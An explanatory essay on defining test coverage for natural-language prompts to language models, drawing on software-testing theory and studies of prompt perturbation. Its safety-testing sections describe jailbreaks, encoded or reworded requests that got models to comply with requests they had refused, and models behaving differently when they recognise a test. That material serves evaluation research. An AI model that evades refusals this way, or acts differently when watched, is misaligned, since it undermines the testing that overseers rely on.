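# Can test coverage be defined for natural language inputs to a model?

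## What test coverage is and what it requires

Test coverage measures how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a piece of software. Testers can rarely try every possible input, so they run the software on a chosen set of inputs, the *test suite*, and check the outputs. The *oracle* is whatever determines whether an output is right or wrong. It may be a person, another program or, for AI systems, a second model. A *coverage criterion* is a rule that lists items to exercise and defines when a test counts as exercising one. Coverage is the share of the listed items that the suite exercises. If a program has 200 lines and a suite runs 180 of them, its line coverage is 90%.

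Programmers have computed test coverage figures for decades, but it is much less clear whether anyone can compute one for a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The input to a language model is a *prompt*, a piece of ordinary text. A user can paraphrase, translate, encode, capitalize or misspell the same request in endless ways, so there is no obvious list of items for tests to cover.

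The difficulty matters most for safety testing. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and a *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to comply with such a request anyway. If a developer tries thousands of known jailbreaks before release and they all fail, the model may be robust in general, or the tests may have missed the kinds of prompts that would work. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected. Passing every test is weak evidence of low risk unless someone can state which set of inputs the tests were meant to cover and how much of that set they covered.

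### Coverage on a five-line program

The program below sets the price of a museum ticket. The museum's rule is that visitors aged 12 and under pay 5 and everyone else pays 10.

```
1  read age
2  price = 10
3  if age < 12:
4      price = 5
5  print price
```

Line 3 contains a mistake. It should test for "12 or less", and as it stands the program overcharges twelve-year-olds.

Suppose a tester tries age 30. The program runs lines 1, 2, 3 and 5, so statement coverage is 80%. Testing age 8 instead runs all five lines and scores 100%. Branch coverage is a stricter criterion that counts the two ways out of line 3. Age 8 takes only one of them, so it scores 50%. A suite with both ages scores 100% on both criteria, but the program gives the right price for each age, so the tests don't reveal the mistake.

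*Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) defines a coverage measure as a function that takes a program, its specification and a test suite and returns a number from 0 to 1. The number does not depend on whether the tests passed. A tester can use the measure to decide when to stop testing by picking a threshold, such as 0.9. But running a faulty line does not always expose the fault, so *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021) treats high code coverage as necessary for assurance but not sufficient.

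Statement and branch coverage are both forms of *structural coverage*, which counts the parts of the program that run. *Input-space coverage* counts kinds of input instead, and a tester can compute it without seeing the code. A tester who has read only the museum's rule might divide visitors into two groups, 12 and under and 13 and over. Ages 8 and 30 cover both groups, and the tester misses the mistake again. If the tester adds a third group for visitors exactly at the age limit, those two ages cover only two thirds of the groups, and the uncovered group contains the one input that fails. The score depends heavily on who drew up the groups and which mistakes they suspected. Even so, *Input Space Coverage Matters* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2020) argues that testers need input-space measures alongside structural ones, since full structural coverage can miss faults that only rare inputs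 trigger.

Structural coverage in its usual form gives almost no information about how well a language model has been tested. The code that runs a model is fairly short and repeats the same arithmetic for every prompt, so even a one-word greeting exercises nearly every line. The model's behaviour comes from numbers set during training. Researchers must therefore either count something finer than lines, as neuron coverage does with a network's units, or count inputs instead of parts of the model.

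### Why counting strings fails

The most literal way to count inputs is to count strings of text. A language model reads text as *tokens*, chunks that are often a short word or part of a longer one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of different strings 20 tokens long is

100,000²⁰ = (10⁵)²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰.

Twenty tokens is about one sentence. A suite of a million prompts would cover only 10⁻⁹⁴ of the possible twenty-token strings. A machine running a billion tests a second since the Big Bang would have tested roughly 4 × 10²⁶ of them.

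Nearly all of these strings are gibberish. But even if only ten tokens make sense at each position, 10²⁰ strings remain, and the same machine would need about 3,000 years to try them. That count covers only prompts of a single sentence, and current models accept prompts thousands of times longer.

So the items have to be classes of strings rather than individual strings. A class of inputs that a criterion treats as a single item is a *cell*. Cells make the total manageable, but someone has to justify letting one tested prompt stand in for a great many untested ones.

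### Four requirements

A coverage figure for prompts needs four things before it can carry much weight:

1. A countable list of items. The total must be finite, or there is no denominator.
2. A workable membership rule, by which testers can determine which item a given input belongs to.
3. The *uniformity assumption*: inputs in the same cell pass or fail together, so that testing one is enough.
4. A link between the score and the faults found. Suites that score higher should catch more of what is wrong.

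Most of this comes from a theory of testing that computer scientists developed between 1975 and 1986. Goodenough and Gerhart began it in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), which asked what a criterion must satisfy for a successful test to prove a program correct. Their answer depends on two properties, which Bougé defines compactly in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing* (1985). A test suite is successful if the program handles every input in it correctly.

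- A criterion is *reliable* if any two suites that satisfy it are either both successful or both unsuccessful.
- A criterion is *valid* if, whenever the program errs on some input, at least one suite that satisfies the criterion is unsuccessful.

If a criterion is both valid and reliable, one successful suite that satisfies it proves the program correct. Suppose such a suite succeeds, but the program gives a wrong output for some input. By validity, some other suite satisfying the criterion fails. But by reliability, either both suites succeed or both fail. This is a contradiction, so the program must be correct for every input.

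The ticket program shows how hard it is for a criterion to be both reliable and valid. The criterion "one test through each way out of line 3" is valid but not reliable, because ages 8 and 30 satisfy it and succeed, while ages 8 and 12 satisfy it and fail. The criterion "test age 8 and nothing else" is reliable but not valid. Zhu and colleagues report that Weyuker and Ostrand proved that every criterion has at least one of the two properties for any given program, so having one is no achievement. If a criterion lacks validity, only successful suites satisfy it, and since those suites all agree with one another, the criterion is reliable.

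Weyuker and Ostrand (1980), in *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains*, shifted attention from whole suites to regions of the input space. On Bougé's account, they wanted testers to divide the inputs into regions that are uniform with respect to correctness, meaning that if the program handles one input in a region correctly, it handles them all correctly. Bougé named this the "uniformity hypothesis", and it is the uniformity assumption in the list above. He also made a point that is important for language models: whether a region is uniform depends on the program and its specification, and no choice of criterion can make it so. In the ticket program, the ages that take the "no" exit from line 3 (12 and above) are not uniform, because the program fails on 12 and passes on 30. Putting 12 in its own region fixes this, but a tester who knows to do that has already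 partly located the fault.

With a language model, the assumption can fail in ways that it can't with the ticket program. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so a test prompt can pass while the same request from a real user fails, even though any sensible grouping would put both in the same cell. Many models also choose their words partly at random, so a single prompt can pass on one try and fail on the next.

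The demand for a usable list has its closest ancestor in Weyuker's axioms of 1986, a set of properties that she thought any reasonable criterion for programs should have. Zhu and colleagues restate them. Four concern the suite directly:

- For every program there is a finite suite that satisfies the criterion.
- For at least one program, a suite short of every possible input satisfies it.
- Adding tests to a suite that satisfies the criterion never spoils it.
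- The empty suite never satisfies it.

These axioms are useful even though they look obvious. Researchers had to redefine data-flow criteria, which track how values travel through a program, because the form that Rapps and Weyuker proposed in 1985 violated the axiom about finite suites. Lists of items typically fail in two ways. Some contain items that no input can reach. In one experiment, Weyuker found that on average 49% of the paths that a data-flow criterion required were unreachable in one group of programs and 56% in another. Other lists are infinite. Path coverage counts every route through a program, and a loop that can repeat any number of times creates infinitely many routes, so no finite suite covers any fixed share of them. A criterion that counted every possible paraphrase of a request as a separate item would have the same problem.

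The membership rule receives less attention in this literature because it takes almost no effort to apply to code. Zhu and colleagues note that a criterion determines what testers must observe. A tool can record which lines of code ran, but no comparable tool identifies which kind of request a prompt makes.

The axioms also admit useless criteria. For example, "the suite contains at least one test" satisfies all four of the axioms just listed. Weyuker had further axioms, but Zhu and colleagues concede that even the full set cannot distinguish most criteria from one another. A criterion can be well defined and still have nothing to do with finding faults, so the link between score and faults has to be a separate requirement.

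### What Howden proved

Howden proved in 1976 that no computable criterion is both reliable and valid for programs in general. This means no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and its specification and return a finite test suite whose success guarantees that the program is correct on every input. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation to Test the Functional Correctness of Programs* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) describes the inference from a finite suite to full correctness as undecidable except for trivial classes of programs.

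An argument that Budd and colleagues make about their own testing method shows why. If an algorithm could always produce such a suite, we could decide whether any two programs compute the same function by generating the suite, running both programs on it and comparing the outputs. No algorithm can decide that in general.

Howden's theorem rules out a general method for finding good finite test suites, but such a suite exists for every program. If the program is wrong, a single input on which it fails is enough, and if it is right, any suite will do. For the ticket program, age 12 is enough. Methods that work on restricted classes of programs can also still exist. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) proves that if a program and its correct version both belong to some known finite set of programs, a finite number of tests can establish whether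 the two are equivalent, and the expected number is at most the logarithm of the size of the set. Chow, in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, similarly restricts the problem by testing only control structures that a finite-state machine can represent.

Howden's theorem fits language models awkwardly. A model accepts prompts up to some maximum length, so it has finitely many possible inputs, and trying them all would be a computable criterion with both properties. That is infeasible because there are 10¹⁰⁰ inputs, not because of the theorem. Restricting attention to a known finite set of programs doesn't help much either, because somebody would have to specify the correct version, and nobody has written down the right response to every request.

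### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Since a guarantee is out of reach, testers use criteria that approximate one, and how well those criteria work has to be measured. The best-known study for ordinary code is by Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*. They drew random subsets of the developers' own tests for five large Java programs, which ranged from about 80,000 to 724,000 lines. The subsets contained 3, 10, 30 or 100 tests and so on, up to 3,000 where a program had enough, with 1,000 subsets of each size for each program and 31,000 in all. For each subset they measured three kinds of code coverage and the mutation score, which is the share of small, deliberately planted faults that the subset detected.

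Inozemtseva and Holmes found that the correlation between coverage and the share of faults detected was always lower when they compared only test suites of the same size. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Before they controlled for size, the correlation ranged from 0.79 to 0.95. But a bigger suite tends both to run more code and to catch more faults, so the two could rise together even if coverage itself contributed nothing. Controlling for size reduced the correlation for Apache POI, a library for handling Microsoft documents, from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size and kind of coverage. For Joda Time, a library for dates and times, it fell from at least 0.80 to roughly zero. Across the five programs, the correlation among suites of the same size was typically low to moderate. Stricter kinds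 of coverage predicted fault detection no better than simple statement coverage.

Inozemtseva and Holmes name several weaknesses in their study. They treated any planted fault that the developers' full suite missed as undetectable, which removed 35% of the faults in one program. Their subsets of the suite also rarely reached very high coverage, and some earlier studies had found a clear benefit only at that level.

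Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, including Holmes himself, raised the more serious objection in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020). They cite a study by Gopinath and colleagues, also from 2014, which compared 250 projects with one another and found that statement coverage strongly predicted the detection of planted faults. Adding suite size to the model did not improve the prediction. Chen and colleagues argue that holding size fixed is a mistake because developers do not set out to write exactly 100 tests or draw tests at random from a pool. Coverage and size are also so closely related that fixing either one is bound to shrink the apparent effect of the other.

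They add that when a study records only whether a suite caught one particular fault, the ordinary correlation between that yes-or-no outcome and a normally distributed score cannot exceed about 0.8. If nine suites in ten catch the fault, it cannot exceed 0.58, even when the underlying relationship is perfect. This limit does not directly affect Inozemtseva and Holmes, who recorded the share of faults caught and used a rank correlation, but the objection to fixing size does apply to them.

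Chen and colleagues have, I think it is fair to say, the better of the argument about method.

Their objection weakens the claim that coverage adds little beyond size. It does not make a high score evidence that a program is sound, and neither side suggests that it does. Both sides treat low coverage as a useful warning that parts of a program are untested. A criterion for prompts should also at least pick out suites that find more failures than the same number of prompts chosen at random.

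### Prompt coverage in another sense

*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) proposes a criterion with a similar name but a different purpose. It applies when programmers describe software in a prompt and a language model writes the code. The criterion splits the prompt into separate requirements and gives the share that the tests of the resulting code check. One example is a prompt for a function with three requirements: it must average the whole numbers between two limits, round the result and convert it to binary, and return −1 if the limits are in the wrong order. A test suite that never puts the limits in the wrong order covers only two of these requirements, even if it runs every line of a faulty program that omits the check.

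Tambon and colleagues use a language model to decide whether a test covers a requirement. They steer the model's attention towards the requirement and measure whether the test becomes less surprising, meaning that the model assigns it a higher probability. The requirement counts as covered if surprise falls by more than a set threshold. Tests generated to raise this score revealed 49% and 57% of the faults on two standard collections of programming tasks, compared with 18% and 24% for tests generated to raise code coverage.

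Those are good results for testing code, but the items are the requirements within one prompt, and the software under test is the code the model generated. The score doesn't measure how the model would have responded if the programmer had worded the same request differently.

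## When two prompts count as the same request

Testing the ticket program required grouping visitors so that the program would be right for everyone in a group or wrong for everyone in it. The natural way to group prompts is by request. A tester could put every way of asking for the same thing into one cell and use a single test to represent them all. This requires a rule for deciding when two prompts ask for the same thing.

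### Perturbations and metamorphic relations

A *perturbation* takes a prompt x and returns a prompt x′ with a different form, for example the same words in capitals. A perturbation is *intent-preserving* if x′ expresses the same request as x.

Testers pair perturbations with a demand on the model's behaviour, known as a *metamorphic relation*. As *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) defines it, the relation has two halves, one about inputs and one about outputs:

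R_in(x, x′) ⇒ R_out(f(x), f(x′))

Here f is the model. If R_in holds for the inputs x and x′, R_out should hold for their outputs. For a model that labels reviews as positive or negative, R_in might be "x′ is x with one word replaced by a synonym" and R_out might be "the two labels match". For safety testing, R_out might be "the model refuses both prompts or answers both".

The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) credits the method to Chen, who proposed it for programs whose correct output is unknown or too hard to work out. The tester compares two outputs and needs no other oracle. This comparison misses errors that the model repeats consistently, so a model that names Lyon as the capital of France in reply to every wording satisfies the relation. The relation also requires a perturbation that preserves the request. If x′ asks for something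 new, a different answer is correct, and the tester records a false failure.

Coverage measured by counting metamorphic relations depends on how many have been collected so far. The testing tool in *LLMORPH* (2026) implements 36 of the 191 relations its developers have collected, or 19%, but anyone can add more.

### The variants of one harmless request

"Name the capital city of France" has 26 letters, which makes its variants easy to count.

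**Casing.** Each letter can be a capital or not, so a prompt of 26 letters has 2²⁶ = 67,108,864 casings. A tester who ran a thousand prompts a second could try them all in under 19 hours. Every extra letter doubles the total, and a prompt of 100 letters has about 10³⁰ casings. Changing the case nearly always preserves intent, although changing "turkey exports" to "Turkey exports" can change the topic from the bird to the country. Arabic and Japanese scripts have no letter case, so a prompt translated into either language may have only one casing.

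If a typo replaces one letter with another, a 26-letter prompt has 26 × 25 = 650 variants with one typo. It has 203,125 variants with two typos (325 pairs of positions × 25²) and more than 40 million with three. The list is finite for any fixed number of typos, but typos are more likely than changes in casing to alter what the prompt asks for. Replacing one letter turns "Name the capital city of Iran" into a question about Iraq. If all 26 letters can change, the list contains every phrase with the same word lengths, including some unrelated requests and a majority that are gibberish.

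**Encodings.** A sender can write the request in Morse code, in Base64 (a standard way of representing data as ordinary characters) or in a cipher that replaces each letter according to a fixed table. There are 26! such tables, about 4 × 10²⁶, and people can invent new schemes or combine existing ones, so no list of encodings can be complete. Whether an encoded prompt counts as the same request depends on whether the model receiving it can decode it. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) tested models including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on encoded harmless text and found that they could decode only schemes common in their training data. They struggled with Bacon's cipher, a simple but rarer scheme that also made the text nearly eight times longer in tokens. Newer models may decode more. A model may therefore pass an encoded safety test only because it could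 not decode the request.

**Translations.** A prompt has too many correct translations into any one language to list in practice. In *HyTER*, Dreyer and Marcu (2012) built a tool that compactly records all the correct translations of a sentence, and found that naturally occurring sentences have billions of them. Software can also reword a prompt by translating it into another language and back. According to the documentation of *perturber* (2026), a tool that generates perturbed prompts, a more distant intermediate language makes the result drift further from the original. The expected relation between outputs also needs care, since a model asked in French may properly reply in French.

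**Paraphrases.** "What is France's capital?" is clearly the same request. "Which city is the seat of the French government?" has the same answer, but only because France's government sits in its capital. The Dutch government sits in The Hague, while the capital of the Netherlands is Amsterdam. Researchers have tried to make paraphrases easier to handle by listing types of change. *perturber* has separate operators for changing vocabulary, simplifying, and rewriting in a formal, casual, academic, legal or childlike style. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) sorts changes into types such as vocabulary, syntax and word form. A tester can check off such types, but each covers an unlimited number of wordings. Keeping to recognised types also doesn't guarantee that the meaning stays the same, since *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic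 similarity above word level* (2022) gives cases where a recognised kind of small substitution leaves two texts that differ substantially in meaning.

### Small edits add up

To sort prompts into cells that don't overlap, a tester needs an *equivalence relation*. Every prompt must be equivalent to itself, and if A is equivalent to B, then B must be equivalent to A. The relation must also be *transitive*, meaning that if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. "Means nearly the same" is not an equivalence relation because it isn't transitive.

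Take the rule that two prompts make the same request if they differ by one mistyped letter, and change only the last word of the example:

France → Frence → Freece → Greece

Each step from "France" to "Frence" to "Freece" to "Greece" changes one letter, and "Frence" is clearly a slip for "France". The rule counts each neighbouring pair as the same request, so it links a request whose answer is Paris to one whose answer is Athens. Measuring every variant against the original does not solve the problem. "Name the capital city of Freece" is one of the 203,125 double substitutions of the French request and one of the 650 single substitutions of the Greek one, so it belongs to both cells, and a tester cannot tell whether a model that replies "Athens" has passed.

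Paraphrase chains behave the same way. Many readers would accept "Name Australia's main city" as a loose version of "Name Australia's capital city", and "Name Australia's biggest city" as a loose version of "Name Australia's main city", but the capital is Canberra and the biggest city is Sydney. Merging all prompts connected by a chain would restore transitivity, but it would also put different requests into the same cell.

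Strict sameness of meaning, however, is transitive. The blog post *Is synonymy transitive?* (2023) explains that if "x is equivalent to y" means F(x) = F(y) for some property F, the relation is transitive because equality is. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) proves transitivity for the case where two statements are equivalent if each is true exactly when the other is. Recent work often assumes that equivalence classes of this kind exist. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, requires a model's confidence to depend on a question's equivalence class and not on its wording.

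But a tester has to compute F. In *Congruence of Meaning*, Suppes describes a large philosophical literature that struggled to find a satisfactory criterion for when two expressions are synonymous. Truth conditions don't determine whether two prompts are the same request either, because a prompt such as "Name the capital city of France" is neither true nor false.

F could be the correct response, which a tester can sometimes compute. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) separates *semantic* equivalence, where sentences express the same proposition, from *task* equivalence, where they share an underlying task or correct response. Classing prompts by correct response alone divides them cleanly, but it puts "Which city contains the Louvre?" in the same cell as the request for the capital. The problem is worse in safety testing, because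 the correct response to every request that a model should refuse is a refusal. All of those requests fall into one cell, even though seeing a model refuse one is little evidence that it would refuse the rest.

In practice, researchers often group texts by similarity and try to limit the resulting errors. *A Multi-cascaded Model with Data Augmentation for Enhanced Paraphrase Detection* (2019) treats paraphrase as an equivalence relation to generate extra training pairs, but calls transitivity a strong property for noisy text and caps the length of chains of paraphrases.

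In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), language models repeatedly rephrased 30 news documents under instructions to keep the full meaning. The texts rapidly lost both wording and meaning, and the loss was steepest when three different models took turns, particularly after 100 rounds. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) found less drift. For most models, similarity to the original dropped at the first paraphrase and then held roughly steady, partly because the texts tended to alternate between two versions. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), some chains kept drifting and others settled into short cycles. A chain of paraphrases therefore doesn't always lead to a different request, but a single chain that does is enough to break the division into cells.

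### What a similarity threshold hides

Testers usually approximate sameness with a similarity score and a threshold. An *embedding model* turns each text into a long list of numbers, which a tester can treat as an arrow in space. *Cosine similarity* is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The tester picks a threshold, such as 0.80, and accepts any variant that scores at least that much.

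A similarity threshold between pairs of prompts guarantees little over two steps. A cosine similarity of 0.80 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. If B is that far from A, and C is that far from B, then A and C can be 74 degrees apart, with a similarity of only 0.28. Even at the strict threshold of 0.98, where each step is at most 11.5 degrees, eight steps can reach a right angle.

The threshold also has a large effect on how many failures a tester finds. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined two attack programs, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which replaced words in a text with supposed synonyms until a classifier's output changed. One replacement turned a film from a "romantic ride" into a "sappy motorbike". People rated whether such changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly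 agree). TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70, both well below the paper's proposed minimum of 4. The question asked about meaning rather than similarity because people may call two sentences "similar" when only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning.

They then used human ratings to choose stricter similarity thresholds for TextFooler, 0.9 for individual words and 0.98 for whole sentences, and added a grammar checker. TextFooler's success rate on IMDB film reviews fell from 85.0% to 13.9%, and it fell by at least 71 percentage points on all five datasets. Removing the grammar checker raised the success rate by less than two points, so the similarity thresholds caused nearly all of the drop. Strict thresholds probably reject some valid replacements too, so the drop overstates the share of spurious failures. Still, the same classifier looked much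 more robust under a stricter definition of "same meaning".

Morris and colleagues distinguish four constraints that are often conflated in adversarial attacks: the altered text should keep its meaning, be grammatical, differ from the original by a limited number of characters, and not make readers suspect it was changed. They add that preserving the meaning does not always preserve the correct answer. For example, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps a passage's meaning but changes its correct label if the task is to distinguish modern English from early modern English.

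### Testing a developer's own safety claims

*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent attempt at coverage with perturbed prompts. It introduces a method called LEST, which takes the items to be covered from the developer's documents. The researchers applied LEST to the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, in which Anthropic and OpenAI describe how those models behave and how they tested them.

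The team first built the list of items. Software extracted 178 candidate statements from sections on self-harm, violent content and bias, and three researchers judged that 56 of them were safety claims. Of these, 29 could be tested by sending prompts. Most of the others concerned internal workings or evaluations that an outsider could not repeat.

The team used 97 test prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of 440 requests that models should refuse. A claim counted as covered if at least two of the three researchers agreed that one of these prompts tested it. Sharing a topic with the claim was not enough, because a prompt about violence does not necessarily test a given claim about violence. Only 17 of the 29 claims were covered, or 58.6%.

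Claim coverage has a finite list of claims and a workable but laborious rule for deciding which prompts exercise each one. The researchers' agreement on these decisions was substantial but imperfect, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.637, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The denominator depends on which claims the developer chose to publish, so a company could raise its coverage by making fewer claims.

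The team then perturbed the 97 seed prompts with seven operators:

- replacing words with near-synonyms;
- inserting an adjective or adverb;
- deleting one;
- changing the first person to the third;
- changing the third person to the first;
- paraphrasing the whole request;
- replacing an identity term, such as a religion or nationality, with another.

The last operator changes whom the request concerns, so it preserves intent only loosely. A program picked prompts and operators at random and returned accepted results to the pool, so one prompt could pass through several operators in turn. The program rejected ungrammatical or unnatural text. Except after identity swaps, it also rejected text whose cosine similarity to the original was below 0.80, a threshold the team later raised to 0.85.

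They also wanted the perturbed prompts to differ from one another, which they measured with *Jaccard distance*, the fraction of the distinct words in two texts that appear in only one of them. "Name the capital city of France" and "Name the capital town of France" have seven distinct words in total and share five, so their distance is 2/7, or about 0.29. "What is the capital of France" is at distance 0.5 from the first prompt. A minimum distance of 0.20 allows both variants, 0.40 allows only the second, and 0.60 allows neither.

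| Minimum distance | Prompts kept | Seeds represented (of 97) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 11,081 | 97 |
| 0.40 | 1,849 | 87 |
| 0.60 | 205 | 48 |

Raising this setting from 0.20 to 0.60 shrank the test set 54-fold and eliminated half the seeds. The team chose 0.40, and a filter for harmless prompts removed another 13, leaving 1,836. The choice is reasonable, but nothing about language models singles out that value, so a reported "share of distinct variants tested" would depend on the setting as much as on the testing.

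### Why most apparent failures were not failures

Both models refused more than 95% of the 97 original requests. Three judge models then voted on whether each response to a perturbed prompt was a refusal. They flagged 312 cases in which a model refused the original but appeared to comply with the perturbed version. Three people checked every flagged case and confirmed 19 (6.1%).

A case could fail the check because the perturbed prompt had lost the original's harmful intent or because the response did not comply with the harmful request. The researchers judged that intent was lost in 159 cases and unclear in 47, and they reached no consensus on 18, which left only 88 (28.2%) with intent preserved. In 94 of the 135 preserved or unclear cases, the response did not comply, whatever the judge models had decided.

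In a general sample of 150 perturbed prompts, 89.3% preserved the original intent. The rate was much lower among the apparent failures because a perturbation that changes the intent is much more likely to look like a failure.

Suppose a museum's chatbot must not give out staff phone numbers, so it refuses "Give me the curator's phone number". If a perturbation changes this to "Give me the museum's phone number", the chatbot correctly answers, and an automatic comparison records a switch from refusal to compliance. A perturbation that preserves the request's meaning produces that record only if the chatbot makes a mistake, but one that changes the meaning can produce it every time the chatbot works correctly.

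The published counts allow a rough estimate of the size of this effect. The two models together produced 3,417 responses to perturbed prompts whose originals they had refused. If 89.3% of those prompts were intact, that makes about 3,050 intact prompts and 365 broken ones. About 3% of the intact prompts (88) led to apparent failures, compared with about 61% of the broken ones (224). A broken perturbation was therefore roughly 20 times as likely as an intact one to lead to an apparent failure, though these figures are approximate because the general sample was small and stratified.

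This happens with any search for rare failures. As the model improves, it has fewer genuine failures, so broken perturbations and judging errors make up a larger share of the flagged cases. Checking a random sample of perturbed prompts cannot fix this, because testers need to know the quality of the prompts that produced failures. A similarity check does not remove the problem either. Identity swaps were exempt from that check, but they were the last step in only 100 of the 312 cases, so at least 59 of the 159 cases with changed intent had passed the 0.85 threshold.

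Human checking of the 312 cases produced only moderate agreement, with a kappa of 0.557. One showcase example is debatable because a request for slurs to use against one group became a question about slurs that would be used against another, which a reader could take as a request for information. Nobody checked the responses that the judge models had passed, so some failures may have gone unnoticed.

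Even so, the 19 confirmed cases count against claim coverage. They contradict 6 of the 9 covered claims for which a refusal was the right test. In each of those 6 cells, the model refused a seed prompt but complied with a variant of it, so the uniformity assumption failed in two thirds of the cells where the team could check it.

### Whether models treat equivalent prompts alike

Safety claims define broad cells. A narrower cell, containing only prompts that people agree make the same request, might work better. Research on *prompt sensitivity* examines whether a model handles such prompts equally well. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites an influential 2024 result from Sclar and colleagues, who found that changing only separators, casing and spacing moved a model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points.

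More recent results are less dramatic and depend heavily on the kind of perturbation. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) perturbed standard question sets and counted an edit as meaning-preserving if it left the correct answer unchanged and removed nothing needed to reach it. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy two commercial models lost under the worst perturbation of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice sets.

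| Model | Word-level changes, such as typos and spacing | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 5.7 |

The low figure for Claude on paraphrases may understate how much rewording affects it. Another language model wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues note that such rewriting can standardise the language and make questions easier. Step-by-step reasoning helped Claude only a little in their tests, reducing the average loss caused by typos, deleted words and extra spaces from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

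They also split the variation in a model's results into a part due to the questions and a part due to the wording. Score each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Then

total variance = variance of the questions' average scores + average variance within a question.

Suppose a model answers one question correctly in all four wordings and another in two of the four. The questions' average scores are 1 and 0.5, which have a variance of 0.0625. The variances within the questions are 0 and 0.25, which average 0.125. Wording therefore accounts for 0.125 of the total variance of 0.1875, or two thirds. Under uniformity it would account for none. Romanou and colleagues found that wording accounted for roughly half of the variance for most of the open-weight models they tested and more than 25% for the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits, because the researchers ran each prompt once and could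 not separate the effect of wording from random variation between runs.

*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on sorting users' requests by purpose. Among the 28 with reasonable accuracy, typos did the most harm and their effect varied most from model to model, while converting everything to lower case did no measurable harm. Qwen2-7B-Instruct was the most accurate model on clean text, but it lost nearly nine times as much accuracy to typos as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did. A tester therefore can't assume that typos harmless to one model are harmless to another, even within the same family.

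Casing matters more when it is unusual. Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, found that alternating capitals and small letters in the part of the text containing the answer lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by up to 14 points. For text-only models that reason before answering, accuracy typically changed by less than half a point. Putting the answer itself in capitals raised accuracy by up to 9 points in the other models, but those capitals act as a hint. The sensitivity to casing probably comes from tokenization, which splits oddly cased words into unfamiliar pieces. In *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025), all-capital prompts reduced accuracy three times as much for a model with an ordinary tokenizer as for one that builds up words from smaller units.

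Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, dispute how much of this is due to the models. They argue that rigid scoring rules mark correct answers wrong when a new wording of the prompt changes the form of the answer. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates each. On one set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.28 across templates under conventional scoring, and 0.005 when a judge model decided whether each answer matched the correct one. *JudgeSense* (2026) objects that a judge model may also be sensitive to the wording of its instructions, and that this sensitivity has to be measured before relying on the judge's scores. But Hua and colleagues also had people mark a sample of answers, and their marks largely agreed with the judge's.

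The study's evidence is convincing for average scores, which most users of such tests want, but less reassuring for coverage, which depends on individual prompts. When people marked the answers to 300 questions under all 12 templates, the verdict was the same every time for 73% of the questions. For the other 27%, a tester who tried only one template would have recorded a pass or a failure depending on which one they picked.

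## Coverage by categories and their combinations

Testers who can't reliably sort prompts by what the user is asking for can still sort them by features that are easier to recognise, such as language or spelling. This is a form of *input-space partitioning*. The tester picks a few features, or *factors*, and divides each into a short list of *levels*, so that every prompt has exactly one level of each factor. Language might have the levels English, French and Spanish. A cell is a combination of one level from each factor, and a test suite covers a cell if at least one prompt in the suite has that combination.

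A grid of this kind has a finite list of items because the tester wrote the list. The membership rule is often easy to apply. For example, a program can check whether a prompt is in capitals. But the number of cells grows quickly, and ten factors with five levels each produce 5¹⁰ cells, or nearly ten million.

Combinatorial testing shortens the list by counting small combinations of levels instead of whole cells. To measure *t-way coverage*, a tester lists every combination of levels for every set of t factors, and works out the share of these combinations that appear in at least one test. With n factors of v levels each, the list has

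C(n, t) × vᵗ

entries, where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t factors from n. Two-way coverage is also known as pairwise coverage. A suite that contains every t-way combination is a *covering array*. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) describes covering arrays as the most common kind of suite in the field, and lists several programs that generate them.

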